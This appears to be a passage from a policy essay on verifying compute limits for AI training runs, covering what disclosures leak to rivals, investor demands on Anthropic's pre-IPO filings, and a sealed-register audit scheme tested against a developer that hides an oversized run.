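Outsiders already have a fair estimate of a developer's total chips, so a range report on that total would protect very little if each range spanned a factor of two. They are much less certain how those chips are divided between research and customers, or how large any one training run is. A share report would therefore reveal something outsiders don't know, even though it leaves out the total.

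Redactions have a similar weakness. METR found it hard even to describe some of the passages Anthropic had removed from its assessment without revealing their contents. But METR could publish its estimate of how much faster Anthropic's research had become. In the equation Tadepalli uses, the exponents on labour and compute add to one, so if research speed and labour (including AI's work) both doubled, research compute must have doubled too. A rival with a good guess about labour could therefore use METR's estimate to work out how much research compute had grown.

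### What investors want to know

Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) argue in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company's filing reveals too little for investors to judge whether its computing capacity will earn a return. Over two-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from sales of Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each or pays to each. It also had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from them, although American rules require companies to file contracts on which their business substantially depends.

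They also want Anthropic to report how many tokens its models process for customers, its revenue and cost per token, and how much of its contracted capacity has been delivered and is in use. They compare this with oil and gas producers, which must report output, average prices and average production costs under common definitions. Anthropic typically commits to capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much customers will buy.

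The case for disclosing contracts and delivered capacity is strong. Rijo puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Outside shareholders will have little control over the company, because its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Outsiders can already estimate capacity fairly well, so disclosing a precise figure would harm Anthropic less than it might seem.

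Token counts are more sensitive. A model with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters performs about 10¹² operations per token when it serves a customer. A rival with the token count could estimate the compute used to serve customers, subtract it from the capacity in use and attribute most of the rest to research, which would supply the missing research share. Publishing token counts a year late would reduce the harm to Anthropic, but investors deciding whether to buy shares need current figures.

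Accounting can also change what a spending figure means. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and treats these leases more like investments, spreading their cost over time. Next year's expense may therefore not be comparable with the $9.9 billion.

### A scheme for A, B, C and D

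The four developers want to show that each keeps every model at or below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They agree on one counting rule that includes reinforcement learning and covers a model's training from its first run onward. They choose an auditor who can read their logs, invoices and accounts. They also agree not to publish an industry total, because a total exposed C.

On the first day of each month, every developer posts one sealed entry in a public register. The entry lists the planned compute, chips and dates for each run the developer plans to start that month. Developers with no planned runs post an entry too. The auditor can open the entries immediately. If C seals a plan for 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its rivals learn nothing from the entry. An honest plan for 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would prompt an objection before the run began. When a run ends, the developer includes the final compute total in its next sealed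 entry.

During training, the auditor reads the cumulative counts every week. Within three days of each reading, it publishes one answer per developer: "no model over the limit", "over the limit" or "could not determine". If a count reaches 4.5 × 10²⁶, the auditor privately warns the developer so that it has time to stop before the limit. All four developers in the example get "no model over the limit", and none gets a warning.

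Every three months, the auditor sends government regulators a range for each developer's largest model, released or not. The ranges are below 10²⁶, 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶, 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, and above 10²⁷. D's model falls in the lowest range and the other developers' models fall in the next one. The auditor doesn't share the ranges with other developers, because A could use D's range and test scores to bound D's efficiency. Regulators don't train models, and they can compare the ranges with company filings. If a developer's spending triples in a year while its range stays the same, they can ask for a closer audit.

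Finally, on four fixed dates a year, the developers publish the sealed records of all runs that ended at least 12 months earlier.

| Report | Who receives it | Expected leakage to rivals | Breach it would catch | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed plan | Everyone sees the seal, and the auditor sees the plan | 0 bits | A run openly planned above the limit | Before training starts |
| Weekly answer | Everyone | 0.6 bits | A logged run that passes the limit | Within 10 days |
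| Quarterly range | Regulators | 0 bits (1.4 bits to regulators) | Growth in chips or spending that the declared runs don't explain | About 3 months, if a closer audit confirms it |
| Exact old figure | Everyone | About 3.9 bits more, at 10% accuracy | A false total that later evidence contradicts | 12 to 15 months after the run ends, or later |

While the runs are under way, rivals learn only that C's run is between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The report that C has not exceeded the limit of 5 × 10²⁶ leaks 0.23 bits to a reader with the running example's starting beliefs. It leaks 0.8 bits to a well-informed rival that already thinks the run took between 2 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. If violators have a 10% chance of escaping the auditor, reports that all four complied lower the chance that at least one has broken the limit from 48% to about 7%.

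The delayed figure does the developers the most harm. If the largest runs grow between twofold and eightfold a year, then without the limit, A's year-old total of 3 × 10²⁶ would put its current run between 6 × 10²⁶ and 2.4 × 10²⁷, which is not much better than a guess. But the old total lets rivals calculate how efficient A was a year ago. In return, everyone can check the auditor's past answers against whatever evidence has since come out. If A's methods stay valuable for longer than a year, A has a reasonable case for a longer delay, as long as the weekly answers continue.

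### Running E through the scheme

E's secret run, which totals 10²⁷ FLOP, passes the limit on day 58. If E logs the run honestly but hopes nobody will look, the weekly answer exposes it by day 68 at the latest. By day 68 the run has used about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 22 days of pretraining remain. If the run were instead reported 30 days after release, the other parties would not learn of it until day 180.

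E is more likely to leave the run out of its logs. The run's pretraining needs about 250,000 H100s for 90 days. Outsiders might not notice those chips in a fleet of a million or more. But at $2 per chip-hour they cost about $1.1 billion, more than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. An auditor that compares the logged chip-hours with invoices and accounts would have a good chance of finding a gap that large. Here, combining two records helps the people checking the limit, and only the auditor needs to see both.

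That check fails if a parent company or a friendly government supplies the chips and E never pays for them. The sealed plan, the weekly answer and the quarterly range would all look normal, and E would omit the run again when it opened its seals a year later.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

The developers should agree in advance on what would make them revise the scheme, because each will be reluctant to admit a problem that benefits it. Two "could not determine" answers in a row for the same developer should trigger a full audit, since a developer that can't hide a breach may try to make its records unreadable. If a developer's sealed plans repeatedly fall far short of its final totals, that suggests it is understating them to avoid objections. A growing gap between the chips a company pays for and the chips in its logs is more serious, even if the company blames delivery delays or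 idle racks.

If several runs end between 4.5 and 5 × 10²⁶, the auditor should recount those first, because a small counting error could hide a breach.

The scheme can also fail while everyone complies. If new models below the limit are as capable as ones that would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP when the agreement began, better training methods have made the limit too high, and the parties have to lower it or add a capability test. If outsiders' estimates of individual runs are regularly within 10% of the figures published a year later, the delay conceals almost nothing, and the developers could publish sooner with little harm to themselves.
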